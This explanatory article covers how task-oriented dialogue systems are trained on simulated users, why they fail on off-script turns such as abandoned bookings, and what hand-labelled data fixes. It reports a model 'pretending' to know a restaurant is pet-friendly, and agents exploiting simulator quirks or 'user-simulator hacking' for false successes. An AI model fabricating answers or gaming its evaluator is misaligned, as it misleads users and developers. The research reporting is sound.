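# Task-oriented dialogue systems trained on simulated users: why they fail on off-script behaviour, and what few-shot annotation repairs

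## What is a task-oriented dialogue system, and why train it on simulated users?

A task-oriented dialogue system, often just called an "agent", is a program that completes a task for its user through conversation. It might book a table, change an order or answer a question about an account by querying databases and calling APIs (interfaces through which one program sends requests to another). Unlike a chat with a general chatbot, the conversation has an outcome that someone can check, such as whether a table for five is booked for 14:30 on Wednesday.

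Task-oriented dialogue systems learn from example conversations, but real conversations with usable labels are scarce. Many developers have therefore trained them with a user simulator, a second program that imitates a customer. This is inexpensive, but it exposes the system only to behaviour that the simulator can produce, while real customers switch subjects halfway, drop a booking, or give details before being asked. How much damage that does, and whether a small set of hand-labelled real dialogues can repair it, depends a good deal on how the systems and the simulators work.

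### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user has asked for a cheap restaurant and the system has answered that there are plenty. She then types, "Do you have anything with Indian food?" Her question passes through all the usual components of a dialogue system, as listed in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016). A language-understanding module maps it to a domain (restaurants), a slot (food) and a value (Indian). A domain is a service area with its own database and actions, and a slot is a named parameter of the request. A state tracker merges this with the earlier turns, so the dialogue state is now a restaurant request with price set to cheap and food set to Indian. The system queries its database for matching restaurants. Then the dialogue policy, which picks the next action, decides whether to suggest one restaurant or ask her to narrow the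 search.

Suppose the system suggests one and offers to reserve it, and she accepts. The reservation still needs a day and a time, so the policy requests both, and she gives Friday at 17:30. The system calls the reservation API with those values and receives a reference number, and a language-generation module puts the reply into words. The reservation is a transaction, an action with effects outside the conversation, so a mistake here does more harm than a mistake in the search.

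The Indian-food question comes from Campagna, Semnani and colleagues (2020), who use it in *A Few-Shot Semantic Parser for Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues with the Precise ThingTalk Representation* to show why context matters. If the system had replied that there were no cheap restaurants, the same question would probably mean that she no longer cares about price, and the right query would specify only Indian food. A model that processes each sentence in isolation can't distinguish the two cases. Their contextual semantic parser takes the dialogue so far along with the new sentence and produces a formal request in ThingTalk, an executable language.

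### Dialogues from two people

To learn this from examples, a model needs conversations with the correct state written beside each turn. In Wizard-of-Oz collection, one person plays the user and another, the wizard, plays the system. MultiWOZ, the corpus that has attracted the most attention, is a set of typed English conversations between a tourist and an information clerk. Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) used 1,249 crowd workers to gather its 10,438 dialogues, 7,032 of which span two to five domains.

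The worker playing the user followed a randomly generated task, such as finding a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, booking it for three people and five nights from Monday, then finding a restaurant in the same area. Software revealed the task bit by bit. Some tasks began with a request that nothing in the database could satisfy, and gave the user an alternative once the wizard reported this. Workers therefore chose their own wording, but many of their changes of mind were scripted. The wizard entered the user's wishes into a web form that queried the database, and the form's contents also served as the annotation of the dialogue state.

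The corpus has seven domains. Later work mostly uses five of them (attractions, hotels, restaurants, taxis and trains), which have 30 slots in total. The other two, hospital and police, have very few dialogues and appear only in the training set, as *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) notes.

Budzianowski and colleagues describe Wizard-of-Oz collection as relatively cheap, while Campagna and colleagues call the resulting datasets expensive. They probably disagree partly about which costs to count. Getting two crowd workers to talk is easy enough, but labelling what they said is hard. Budzianowski and colleagues themselves describe annotating dialogue acts (the intent of a turn plus its slots and values) as arguably the most challenging and time-consuming step.

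The labels also contained many errors, partly because wizards could type free text into the form. In *MultiWOZ 2.1*, Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019) found values that the wizard had entered a turn late, "Thursday" entered as a train's departure time, and "centre" shortened to "cent". Their re-annotation changed over 32% of the state annotations, across 40% of the turns. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020) then changed the states of another 17.3% of user utterances. In *MultiWOZ 2.4*, Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) still changed labels in 41% of the validation and test turns.

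Those percentages slightly overstate the problem, because most of the 30 slots are empty at any given turn, and Ye and colleagues left about 98% of individual slot values unchanged. But the standard score for state tracking counts a turn as correct only if every slot is correct, so one wrong label can cause a correct prediction to be marked wrong for the whole turn. When Ye and colleagues corrected the validation and test labels but left the training data as it was, the test score of one state-tracking model, STAR, rose from 56.4% to 73.6%, which means a good part of what had looked like model error was label error.

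### Dialogues from two programs

A simulator avoids the labelling problem because the program generates each user turn from a meaning that is already specified. Li and colleagues and the Google team described below both adopted the agenda-based simulator, which Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues built at Cambridge and presented in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007).

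The simulated user's state, S = (A, G), consists of an agenda and a goal. The goal, G = (C, R), contains constraints C (what the user wants) and requests R (what the user wants to find out). In the paper's worked example, the constraints are a bar, beer and a central location, and the requests are the bar's name, address and phone number. The agenda A is a stack of things left to say. At the start, the simulator turns every constraint into an act of informing and every request into an act of asking, and puts a goodbye at the bottom. To produce a turn, it takes the top n acts off the stack. The number n is usually small and represents how much initiative the user shows.

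Rules then update the stack after each system turn, pushing one new act for every item in that turn. The goal determines which act. In the example, the system mishears, proposes a wine bar and asks about price. The simulator pushes an answer about price and, above it, a correction about the drinks, so the user first says "No, beer please!" and answers the price question a turn later. The goal can also change, but only in a few ways, such as adding or relaxing a constraint. Schatzmann and colleagues imposed these limits because the space of unrestricted transitions is too large to set by hand or estimate from data. As a result, an agenda-based user never makes a kind of move that its designers left out.

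In a test with 40 people, a dialogue policy trained only on simulated conversations gave a correct recommendation in 145 of 160 dialogues. Each dialogue was a search for a single bar, hotel or restaurant with a known solution, so people had little reason to go off script.

An agenda-based simulator produces acts, though, and a system has to understand sentences. Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2018), in *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play*, at Google, hired people to supply the language. They called the method Machines Talking to Machines. It runs as follows:

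- The developer provides a list of slots and a way to search the database. The framework samples a user goal and a user profile. A verbose user, for instance, gives several constraints in one turn.
- An agenda-based user bot talks to a system bot. The system bot is a finite state machine, a program that steps through fixed stages: gather preferences, query the database, offer matches, revise, complete the transaction.
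- Their exchange yields an outline, in which each turn has a formal label and a stilted template sentence.
- Crowd workers read the whole outline and rewrite it. "Time is evening" becomes "Anytime during the evening works for me."

Because the rewrite keeps the meaning, the label carries over and almost no annotation is needed. Two more workers check each rewrite, which is discarded if either rejects it. The process takes under eight hours. Shah and colleagues released 3,000 dialogues about movie tickets and restaurant tables.

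They also claim that the method covers more varied dialogue flows than Wizard-of-Oz collection does, but the evidence for this is weak. A companion paper, *Bootstrapping a Neural Conversational Agent with Dialogue Self-Play* (Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2018), compares their restaurant dialogues with DSTC2, a corpus of people talking to existing dialogue systems, not to a wizard. Their set had many more distinct single turns for its size, but whole dialogues were about equally varied in the two corpora (93% and 92% of the outlines were unique). They concede the main objection, that a simulator generates only the flows its engineers put into it. They reply that a consumer chatbot needs reliable coverage of the critical interactions first and can learn the rest from real users after launch, which is sensible if the interactions nobody anticipated are rare.

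### Examples to imitate, or a partner to practise with

A simulator can do two different jobs in training. One is to generate labelled examples for supervised learning, where the model learns to reproduce the labels. Machines Talking to Machines uses a simulator this way, as do Campagna and colleagues, who generated about a million dialogues from a state machine.

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by conversing with the simulator. The agent says something, the simulated user responds, and the agent receives a reward at the end, typically for completing the task, minus a small penalty for each turn. This takes thousands of conversations, far more than real users would sit through. A fixed corpus can't replace these conversations because it doesn't record how the user would have answered a different question. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue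 Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) points out that the best strategy may not occur in the corpus, however large it is.

The Google team first trained a movie-booking agent on the rewritten dialogues, then trained it through another 10,000 conversations with the simulator. Human judges rated its turns higher after the second stage.

If the simulator never produces a certain kind of turn, a supervised model has no labelled examples of it and has to generalise from similar ones, while an agent that learns by reinforcement is never trained to respond to it. Li and colleagues also warn that if the simulator is itself learned from data, the agent may exploit the simulator's errors, and the resulting false successes would make the policy look better than it is.

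### Language models in the customer's role

In prominent benchmarks since 2024, a language model instructed to act as a customer has largely replaced the rule-based one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. For each task, GPT-4 played the customer from a short text that gave an identity, a request, some preferences and often a mood. One customer, for example, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. She is in debt and sad, and keeps her messages brief. The agent under test is also a language model. It interprets messages, chooses actions and words its replies by itself, but still acts through database queries and API calls. It must follow a written company policy, and it never sees the customer's instructions.

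Sampling from a language model varies the phrasing between runs of the same task, with much more freedom than templates allow. But Yao and colleagues fixed the outcome by rewriting each instruction until only one final database state was possible, running every retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. A customer who dropped a purchase on a whim would break this design unless the instructions specified that behaviour.

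Later benchmarks extend this setting. Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain where the simulated customer has tools of her own, so the agent must talk her through steps that it can't carry out itself. *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs a simulated customer with an agent for searches, bookings, modifications and cancellations across several domains. *MUA-RL* (2025) and *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which train agents by reinforcement learning, both evaluate on *τ²-Bench*, though such evaluations don't establish whether simulated customers behave like people.

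### Three ways to keep score

Turn accuracy is the share of user turns that the parser gets exactly right when given the correct record of the dialogue so far. Dialogue accuracy counts a turn only if the parser also got every earlier turn right. If the parser errs only on the second of five user turns in a booking, turn accuracy is 80% but dialogue accuracy is 20%, because the error also disqualifies turns three to five. If the only error is on the last turn, both figures are 80%. Campagna and colleagues defend the stricter measure by arguing that the real conversation would have gone differently after a mistake.

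Success rate measures how often the agent completes the task, as judged by the benchmark's own check, without scoring individual turns. Li and colleagues required the agent to book the right movie tickets and answer all the user's questions within a turn limit. They counted a dialogue as a failure when no suitable ticket existed, even if the agent correctly said so. τ-bench compares the final database with the one correct result and searches the agent's messages for required facts. In the water-bottle task, the agent succeeds only if it returns that bottle to the right credit card, changes nothing else, and mentions two specific sums of money. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still pass if it broke company policy by making the return without asking the customer to confirm.

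τ-bench also measures how consistently an agent succeeds, using pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent completes a task in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, and the benchmark averages these estimates over tasks. Six successes in eight trials give a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of about 54% and a pass^8 of zero. When the benchmark appeared in June 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%.

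## What do real users do that simulators leave out?

What one simulator leaves out is known fairly exactly. Campagna and colleagues annotated 265 MultiWOZ dialogues in ThingTalk, the formal language their simulator produces, so they could check whether it could have generated each of the 1,582 user turns. A turn is in-simulation if the simulator can reach the same point in the conversation and then generate a user turn with the same meaning. Otherwise, it is out-of-simulation, or off-script. The wording doesn't matter, so a very oddly phrased request for a cheap hotel can still be in-simulation, while a plain sentence is off-script if the simulated user would never express its meaning at that point.

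By this measure the simulator covered 85.2% of the turns, which is good for a state machine with about fifty kinds of user move (the paper gives both 43 and 54). Another 14.7%, or about 233 turns, were off-script. That share may be slightly higher in new dialogues, because Campagna and colleagues used these same dialogues to refine the simulator.

### Five kinds of off-script turn

The simulated user completes an action in one domain before starting on another. A real user looking for a train might answer "What time would you like to leave?" with "Actually, which museums are in the centre?" This kind of domain switch is by far the most common off-script move that came from the users themselves.

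In a multidomain turn, the user makes requests in two domains at once, which the simulated user never does. One person in the MultiWOZ test set asks for a table for five at Royal Spice on Wednesday at 14:30 and adds, "I also need to find a place to stay." The system has to make the booking, give the reference number and ask what sort of accommodation the user wants, all in one reply.

Eager parameters are transaction details that the user gives before the search is finished. Suppose the system has found nine Indian restaurants and asks which part of town the user prefers. If she answers, "It's for four people, Friday at seven," she has ignored the question and given reservation details before choosing a restaurant.

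An abandoned transaction is one that the user starts and then drops. In an example that Campagna and colleagues adapted from the validation set, the user has asked for a restaurant reservation and the system replies, "What day and time?" The human user says "Nevermind. Not at this time," and asks for the postcode of the Holiday Inn Cambridge, whereas the simulated user never breaks off at this point. The turn also fits the description of a domain switch, because it moves from restaurants to hotels, so the classes overlap somewhat.

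The largest class, which Campagna and colleagues call "unknown agent state", has more to do with the agent than the user. In these cases, the wizard has just said something that the simulator's own agent never says in that situation. For instance, a wizard might ask how many people are staying before the user has picked a hotel. The reply "Three of us" is ordinary, but if the simulated agent never asks the question that early, no simulated user has answered it at that point.

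| Class | Share of turns | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown agent state | 6.3% | 100 |
| Domain switch | 4.0% | 63 |
| Eager parameters | 0.9% | 14 |
| Multidomain turn | 0.8% | 13 |
| Abandoned transaction | 0.5% | 8 |
| Other off-script turns | 2.2% | 35 |
| All off-script turns | 14.7% | 233 |

The counts come from rounded percentages, so they could be off by about one. The accuracies Campagna and colleagues published for eager parameters and multidomain turns fit counts of 15 and 12 slightly better. With only eight abandoned transactions, the underlying rate could easily be half or double the 0.5% in the table. Their trained parser did worst on the two rarest classes.

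### How many conversations go off script

An off-script rate of 14.7% per turn may sound tolerable, but a booking takes several turns, and these dialogues average about six. If each turn independently had a 14.7% chance of being off-script, the share of dialogues with at least one such turn would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.147)^6 \approx 0.61$$

or about 61%.

Turns aren't independent, though, and clustering would lower this figure. A wizard with unusual habits, or a user who likes to jump between topics, will produce several off-script turns in one dialogue, so the same number of turns affects fewer dialogues. Under independence, an affected dialogue would contain about 1.4 off-script turns on average. If the real average were two, the 233 turns would affect about 44% of dialogues, and if it were three, about 29%.

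The 61% is also too high for a deployed system because it includes unknown agent states, most of which probably reflect the habits of MultiWOZ's human wizards. Campagna and colleagues use the same agent program in simulation and deployment, and they designed it to leave the simulated space of dialogues only if the user does so first. Unknown agent states should therefore be much rarer in deployment. Without them, 8.4% of turns are off-script, and the same calculation gives about 41% of dialogues, again without allowing for clustering.

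### Why MultiWOZ probably understates the problem

MultiWOZ may understate how often real users go off script, by an amount that is hard to quantify. Its written tasks mostly had workers request things the system could look up or book. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation*, call the result "user familiarity bias", meaning that the data come from people who behave as if they already know exactly what the system can do. One task they reproduce describes a guesthouse to find and book, then adds, "Make sure you get the reference number." A worker with that instruction has little reason to drop the booking halfway, which may be why so few did.

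The ThingTalk annotation offers some independent evidence of this bias. ThingTalk can't represent questions outside the five domains or questions the database can't answer, yet Campagna and colleagues could use it to represent 99.8% of the user utterances in the test set. So at most about 0.2% of the turns, around 15 out of 7,271, asked for something the system couldn't provide. Customers without a task sheet would very likely make such requests more often. Campagna and colleagues expect the gap between simulated and real dialogue to widen outside Wizard-of-Oz data.

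The bias may not have the same direction for every class. A worker who can see the day and the party size in the task may well give them early, so written tasks could inflate the number of eager parameters. But the direction seems fairly clear for abandoned bookings and unsupported requests.

Kim and colleagues tested what happens without this familiarity. They recruited 20 people at a technology company and asked each to hold five typed conversations with GALAXY, a dialogue model among the best on the MultiWOZ leaderboard, which they had fine-tuned on that dataset. Ten participants had closed goals, taken from MultiWOZ's restaurant and hotel tasks. The other ten had open goals, which were similar but included up to two requests that the system doesn't support, such as finding a restaurant that allows pets.

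After one conversation was lost to a technical problem, 50 closed-goal and 49 open-goal dialogues remained. Participants finished 24 of the closed-goal dialogues without any inconvenience, but only 4 of the open-goal ones. They showed no sign of learning to work around the system's limits over the five conversations.

Kim and colleagues then labelled the faulty system turns. The system contradicted itself, repeated itself, produced clumsy sentences and did arbitrary things, such as making a booking nobody had requested, about equally often with closed and open goals. But irrelevant replies rose from 14.6% of turns with closed goals to 23.4% with open goals, and errors they call "pretending" rose from 2.4% to 23.6%.

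Pretending means that the system acts as though it has handled a request it cannot handle. One participant asked whether Wagamama was pet-friendly. The system had no information about pets, but it replied "Yes it is" and offered to make a booking, which the participant accepted. No participant complained about pretending, presumably because users cannot tell a confident wrong answer from a right one during the conversation. It may therefore have also occurred in some of the four trouble-free conversations. When Kim and colleagues asked gpt-4-turbo, a much stronger language model, the same question, it replied that Wagamama does not allow pets, which was just as unfounded.

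The gap between 4 and 24 is partly a result of the study's design, because the open goals contained requests that the system couldn't fulfil. The best available outcome was often a polite refusal, and some participants might have counted even that as an inconvenience. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often customers make such requests in practice, so their result isn't an estimate of how often a deployed system would fail. The closed-goal result is arguably just as informative, since a model trained on MultiWOZ caused trouble in 26 of 50 conversations with people who were following MultiWOZ's own tasks.

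Unsupported requests are also a different problem from a change of course. A user who drops her restaurant booking to ask for a hotel's postcode wants something the system can provide, so the system only has to detect the change. A few labelled examples could plausibly help with that. They can't add missing information about pets to the database, although they might train the system to say that the information is unavailable.

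### People with a bus to catch

The participants in that study were still playing a part. A good source on people who actually need something is Let's Go, a Carnegie Mellon University telephone service that gave bus times to callers in Pittsburgh when the transit authority's human operators were off duty. In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (2007), Ai, Raux and colleagues compared 102 calls by recruited subjects with 200 from the public. The 39 subjects called from a laboratory and followed three scenarios, such as getting from the university to downtown before 7pm.

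The completion rate was 80.7% for the subjects and 67% for the public, even though one of the three scenarios required a change of buses, which the system didn't explicitly handle. Both figures probably overestimate success, because a call counted as complete if the system gathered enough information to query its database and reported a result, even if it had misunderstood the caller.

Real callers interrupted the system and asked for help more often than the subjects did, used the telephone keypad more, and said less per turn. When the system asked what it could do for them, most real callers named a bus route, apparently because they knew which bus they wanted and only needed the time. The subjects often began with a departure point or a destination, which is what the scenario had given them. The scenario influenced what they asked for, even though Ai and colleagues used maps and pictures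 to avoid suggesting wording.

Ai and colleagues found a similar overall mix of dialogue acts in recruited subjects and real callers, and suggest that a simulator trained on either group would behave much the same at that level. But they sorted user actions into only three types: giving information, answering yes or no, and everything else. Real callers produced significantly more of "everything else", which is probably where an abandoned request would be counted. Some of it may have been noise, since among the utterances checked by hand, 20% of those from real callers contained only background sound, against 2% of those from subjects. The system covered only bus timetables, so callers had no other domain to switch to.

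A later comparison on the same telephone line shows that laboratory tests can also rank systems wrongly. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of three systems, first with speech researchers who followed scenarios and then with real callers. Task completion fell from 64.9% to 60.3% for the first system, from 74.6% to 71.9% for the second, and from 89.4% to 64.6% for the third. The first two drops could easily be chance, but the third is far too large for that, and it moved the clear winner of the laboratory test into second place.

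Much of that drop came from speech recognition, which typed conversations don't involve. The third system's word error rate was 27.9% with the researchers and 42.5% with the public. But recognition errors also depend on what callers say. The system that did best with real callers always asked for one piece of information at a time, and Black and colleagues think this probably helped its recogniser. Asking this way also makes callers less likely to say something unexpected, but it makes calls longer.

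In *Beyond Turing*, Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019) argue that recruited people behave differently from real users because their motives differ. They define a real user as someone with a personal need for what the system offers, while a paid worker earns the same money whether or not the answer is right. In a dialogue from DSTC2, a restaurant corpus, a paid user asks for Eritrean food. The system asks her to confirm that she wants "any kind of food", and she says yes. Eskenazi and colleagues wrote an alternative ending in which a real user objects and explains that Eritrean food is like Ethiopian or Somalian. Because they invented this ending, the comparison illustrates their argument but doesn't prove it.

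Their picture of paid workers as hasty doesn't quite fit the Let's Go data, where recruited callers stayed on the line longer than the public and seemed more patient. The form of payment might explain this. Ai and colleagues paid subjects for their time, with no bonus for success and no reason to hurry, whereas a crowd worker earns more per hour by finishing sooner. MultiWOZ relied on crowd workers, so haste is probably the more relevant worry there. The quickest way through a task is usually to answer the system's last question, which is also what a simulated user does. Neither Let's Go study counted how often users changed course, so it is unknown how far this lowers the 14.7%.

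Real users often behave predictably, however. *Plan-Grounded Large Language Models for Dual Goal Conversational Settings* (Glória-Silva, Ferreira et al., 2024) draws on 3,600 conversations in which members of the public used an Alexa assistant to follow recipes. Users simply moved through the steps much more often than they asked questions or made other detours, so when Glória-Silva and colleagues built a simulator from these conversations, they raised the frequency of detours to give their model enough examples. The users' messages were still noisy, partly because of speech-recognition errors and partly because people changed their minds mid-sentence.

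## Why does a model trained on simulated dialogues fail on these turns?

A parser trained only on simulated dialogues can get a simple request wrong when a user drops a restaurant booking with "Nevermind" and asks for a hotel's postcode. This happens because in every training example the user continued with the booking at that point.

### What training rewards

Campagna and colleagues trained their parser on examples with three parts: the formal dialogue so far (d), the user's utterance (x) and the correct formal request (u). Training reduces the average of −log P(u | d, x) over the examples. This loss is high when the parser gives the correct request a low probability.

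All the simulated examples come from in-simulation dialogues, a set that Campagna and colleagues call D_Sim. The agent leaves this set only if the user leaves it first, and the simulated user never does. Simulating another million dialogues would therefore cover D_Sim more densely but would not add any dialogues from outside it.

The loss on simulated data contains no term for off-script turns. Two parsers that agree on every simulated dialogue get the same loss, even if one always handles abandoned bookings correctly and the other never does. Training therefore does nothing to discourage the rule "after the system asks for a day and time, the reply continues the booking", which is true of every simulated dialogue.

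ThingTalk makes this shortcut fairly easy for a parser to learn. If the user answers "At 17:30 on Friday", the correct output repeats the pending reservation and fills in the day and time. If she drops the booking and asks about hotels instead, the correct output is only a hotel query, so the parser must leave out the reservation to show that she abandoned it. In simulated data, copying the reservation is always correct at this point.

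An off-script turn can also cause problems in later turns. Once a user has switched domains midway, even an ordinary answer may come in a context absent from the training data. The parser's input format probably limits this problem. To keep the input short, Campagna and colleagues retain only the last query and the last action in each domain, which makes many unusual histories look like familiar ones.

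### How clear does "never mind" have to be?

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how missing examples affect the interpretation of a sentence:

$$P(\text{abandon} \mid \text{utterance, context}) \propto P(\text{utterance} \mid \text{abandon, context}) \times P(\text{abandon} \mid \text{context})$$

The last factor is the prior, the share of users who abandon the transaction at this point. If the simulator never abandons a transaction, the prior in its data is zero, so the product is zero whatever the user says.

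Now suppose that 1% of users abandon at this point, and that the user's words are 50 times likelier from someone who is abandoning than from someone who is continuing. Then

$$P(\text{abandon} \mid \text{utterance, context}) = \frac{50 \times 0.01}{50 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.34$$

or about 34%. A parser that picks the likelier reading would still continue the booking, despite fairly strong evidence against it. To reach even odds, the words would have to be 99 times likelier under abandonment, or the prior would have to rise to about 2%. When the prior is this low, a small change in how often the training data contain a behaviour can reverse the decision.

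This is an idealised illustration with invented numbers. A neural parser learns the probability of the output directly, rather than estimating the two factors separately and multiplying them, and that probability never reaches exactly zero. Someone abandoning a booking is also probably much more than 50 times as likely to say "Nevermind. Not at this time" as someone who isn't, so the reply would easily overcome a 1% prior. The prior matters more for a vaguer reply such as "Actually, is there a Holiday Inn in Cambridge?", which might mean the user has dropped the restaurant or only has a side question.

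Pre-training can supply some of what the simulated data lack. Campagna and colleagues started from BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters that had already been trained to reconstruct corrupted text. That text contains many ways of calling something off, which gives the model a reasonable basis for recognising what an abandoning user might say. But general text doesn't show how often customers abandon a booking at this point, or that the parser's ThingTalk output should then omit the reservation. This fits their observation that, after they added the hand-labelled dialogues, the parser responded well to strong signals in the utterance but remained biased towards cases common in training.

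### Unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar flow

An unfamiliar flow, where the user makes a move that the simulator doesn't make at that point, is easy to confuse with unfamiliar wording. Here are four possible replies to "What day and time?" during a restaurant booking:

| | Familiar flow | Unfamiliar flow |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar wording** | "Friday at 17:30." | "I need a cheap hotel in the north." |
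| **Unfamiliar wording** | "Half five Friday, if they can squeeze us in." | "Scrap that, we'd better sort out beds first." |

The exact reply at the top right may appear thousands of times in the parser's training data, but always at the start of a dialogue or after a completed booking. Paraphrasing the data doesn't help, because it keeps the meaning of each turn and the order of the turns. The same is true of the crowd workers' rewrites in Machines Talking to Machines.

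Dialogues written by crowd workers can also have a narrow flow. Ganhotra, Moore and colleagues argue in *Effects of Naturalistic Variation in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2020) that this is partly because the workers don't think to act out everything real users do. They studied the effect of natural variation on two datasets, the Stanford Multi-Domain Dataset and bAbI, which is a set of restaurant-search tasks from Facebook AI Research. A program generated most of the bAbI dialogues, and their wording varies very little.

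Earlier work on bAbI showed that unfamiliar wording alone could badly hurt a model without large-scale pre-training. Bordes and Weston trained a memory network, an early neural model for dialogue, on 1,000 of the generated dialogues, and it scored 100% on another 1,000. *Bootstrapping incremental dialogue systems from minimal data* (2017) tested this kind of network on bAbI+, which adds hesitations, restarts and self-corrections to the users' sentences. The network predicted the final API calls very poorly, even after training on the full bAbI dataset. It failed mostly because of the wording, since the users still wanted the same things.

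One of the bAbI tasks uses conversations with human users, taken from DSTC2, instead of simulated ones. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) points out that these dialogues are more complex in both their wording and the task itself, and that earlier comparisons of models hadn't controlled for the difference. A low score on them therefore doesn't show whether the wording or the task caused the failures.

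The wording gap is probably smaller for a pre-trained parser. Campagna and colleagues had another model paraphrase each simulated utterance, and adding the paraphrases raised turn accuracy only from 61.8% to 61.9%. But their filtering weakens this evidence. To remove paraphrases that had changed the meaning, they discarded every one that a parser trained on the original synthetic data misread. This also removes valid paraphrases that the parser doesn't yet understand, which are the ones it could have learned most from.

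Some turns in the validation set had the same context and meaning as a training example, apart from the slot values, so mainly their wording was new. The final parser got 93.1% of these right, compared with 82.4% of the other turns that the simulator could have generated. Both groups contain real users' wording, so much of the difference probably comes from the less familiar dialogue flow in the second group, although users may also use simpler sentences in common situations. The final parser had also trained on some real dialogues, which would have helped with wording.

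Generating more data alone doesn't close the flow gap. In the ticket-booking experiments of *Dialog Simulation with Realistic Variations for Training Goal-Oriented Conversational Systems* (2020), the gains from more data levelled off at 1,000 dialogues when only the language varied, but continued for two of the three models when the flow varied too.

### When the simulator is a practice partner

In reinforcement learning, the simulated user does more than provide examples, because her reply determines which situation the agent faces next. Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, shows why that matters. It maintains an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each exchange, it updates the estimate:

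$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the state that results from the user's reply, α sets the size of the update, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The update changes only the estimate for the state and action that just occurred. If no simulated reply leads to a state, its estimates keep their arbitrary starting values.

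Learning algorithms usually make the agent try random actions so that it discovers new strategies. This doesn't solve the problem, because it randomises the agent's behaviour and not the user's. An agent can try every possible question after "What day and time?" without meeting a user who changes her mind. Modern agents are neural networks, which can generalise from the states they visited in training, but their behaviour in unvisited states has never been corrected by rewards.

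The agent also learns to exploit anything the simulator does too reliably. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained agents to book a single flight. The agent had to fill and confirm four slots: the two cities, the date and the time. Each slot was unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 3⁴ = 81 states. None of these states represents a caller who no longer wants the flight. The agent lost a point for each action and gained 20 for completing the booking.

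They used three simulators, all trained on 697 real conversations with travel-booking systems:

- The bigram model picks a user response from the last system action alone.
- The Levin model allows only conventional kinds of response to each system action.
- The Pietquin model extends the Levin model with a simple representation of the user's goal, memory and satisfaction.

With all three simulators, the agent learned to begin by asking for all four slots at once. On average, the learned strategies requested more than 90% of the unknown slots in each state, while the hand-written systems in the original data requested between 24% and 43%. Asking real callers so many questions at once would probably lead to misunderstandings and hang-ups. None of the simulators modelled these problems, so asking for everything at once was the agent's shortest way to a completed booking.

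### Training with one simulator and testing with another

Schatzmann and colleagues then tested each strategy on the simulators it hadn't trained with. They gave 25 points for each slot filled and another 25 for each slot confirmed, and subtracted one point per system action. On its own simulator, the bigram strategy scored 129.9, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-written system. It scored only 62.9 on the Pietquin simulator.

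The strategy failed because of a quirk in the bigram simulator. In many states, the strategy only repeated a value back to the user, as in "flying from Boston", without asking a question. The bigram simulator responded anyway, because it had learned from real turns in which such a repetition came with a question. The Pietquin simulator, like most people, often said nothing, so the agent wasted many turns waiting for a response.

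Strategies trained with the Levin and Pietquin simulators still did well on the bigram simulator. All three strategies scored about the same there, so a developer who tested only with the bigram simulator would have seen no difference between them. Schatzmann and colleagues conclude that a strategy trained with a good simulator generalises well to others, but three simulators are weak evidence for this, especially as the Pietquin model extends the Levin model. Testing across simulators also can't expose a weakness that they all share. All three simulators cooperated with an agent that asked four questions at once, so asking that way did no harm in any of these tests.

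The same pattern appeared in a more complex setting sixteen years later. Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-independent User Simulation with Transformers for Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, compared a hand-written agenda-based simulator with TUS, a neural simulator that they trained on MultiWOZ. They trained agents with each and measured success rates on both:

| Simulator used for training | Tested on agenda-based simulator | Tested on TUS |
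|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based | 93% | 58% |
| TUS | 79% | 69% |

The agent trained on the agenda-based simulator lost 35 percentage points when tested on TUS. Lin and colleagues found that its success rate on TUS barely improved during training, even as it approached a near-perfect score on its own simulator. The agent trained with TUS did better on the agenda-based simulator than on TUS itself, which suggests that TUS is the harder of the two.

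But when Lin and colleagues tested both kinds of agent with people, each succeeded in 83% of dialogues. With 156 participants and 400 dialogues for each kind of agent, the trial could probably have detected a difference close to the 11-point gap between 58% and 69%. A drop on an unfamiliar simulator is therefore not a good estimate of what will happen with people, since that simulator may be unrealistic in its own ways.

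The human test is also limited, because its participants were crowd workers with randomly generated goals, who had little reason to go off script, and because they judged success themselves. Neither simulator represents every off-script move. TUS can mention two domains in one turn, but its users can only give or request information, so they have no explicit way to cancel. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that simulators trained on data fail to capture rare actions, so the agent can't explore the paths that follow from them.

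Agents can also overfit to simulators based on language models, a problem that Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) call "user-simulator hacking" in *LOGIGEN*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, playing the customer. They set DeepSeek's sampling temperature to 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other.

Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. If one word is twice as probable as another at temperature 1.0, it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable at 0.1. The customer simulated at low temperature therefore says nearly the same thing whenever the conversation reaches the same point.

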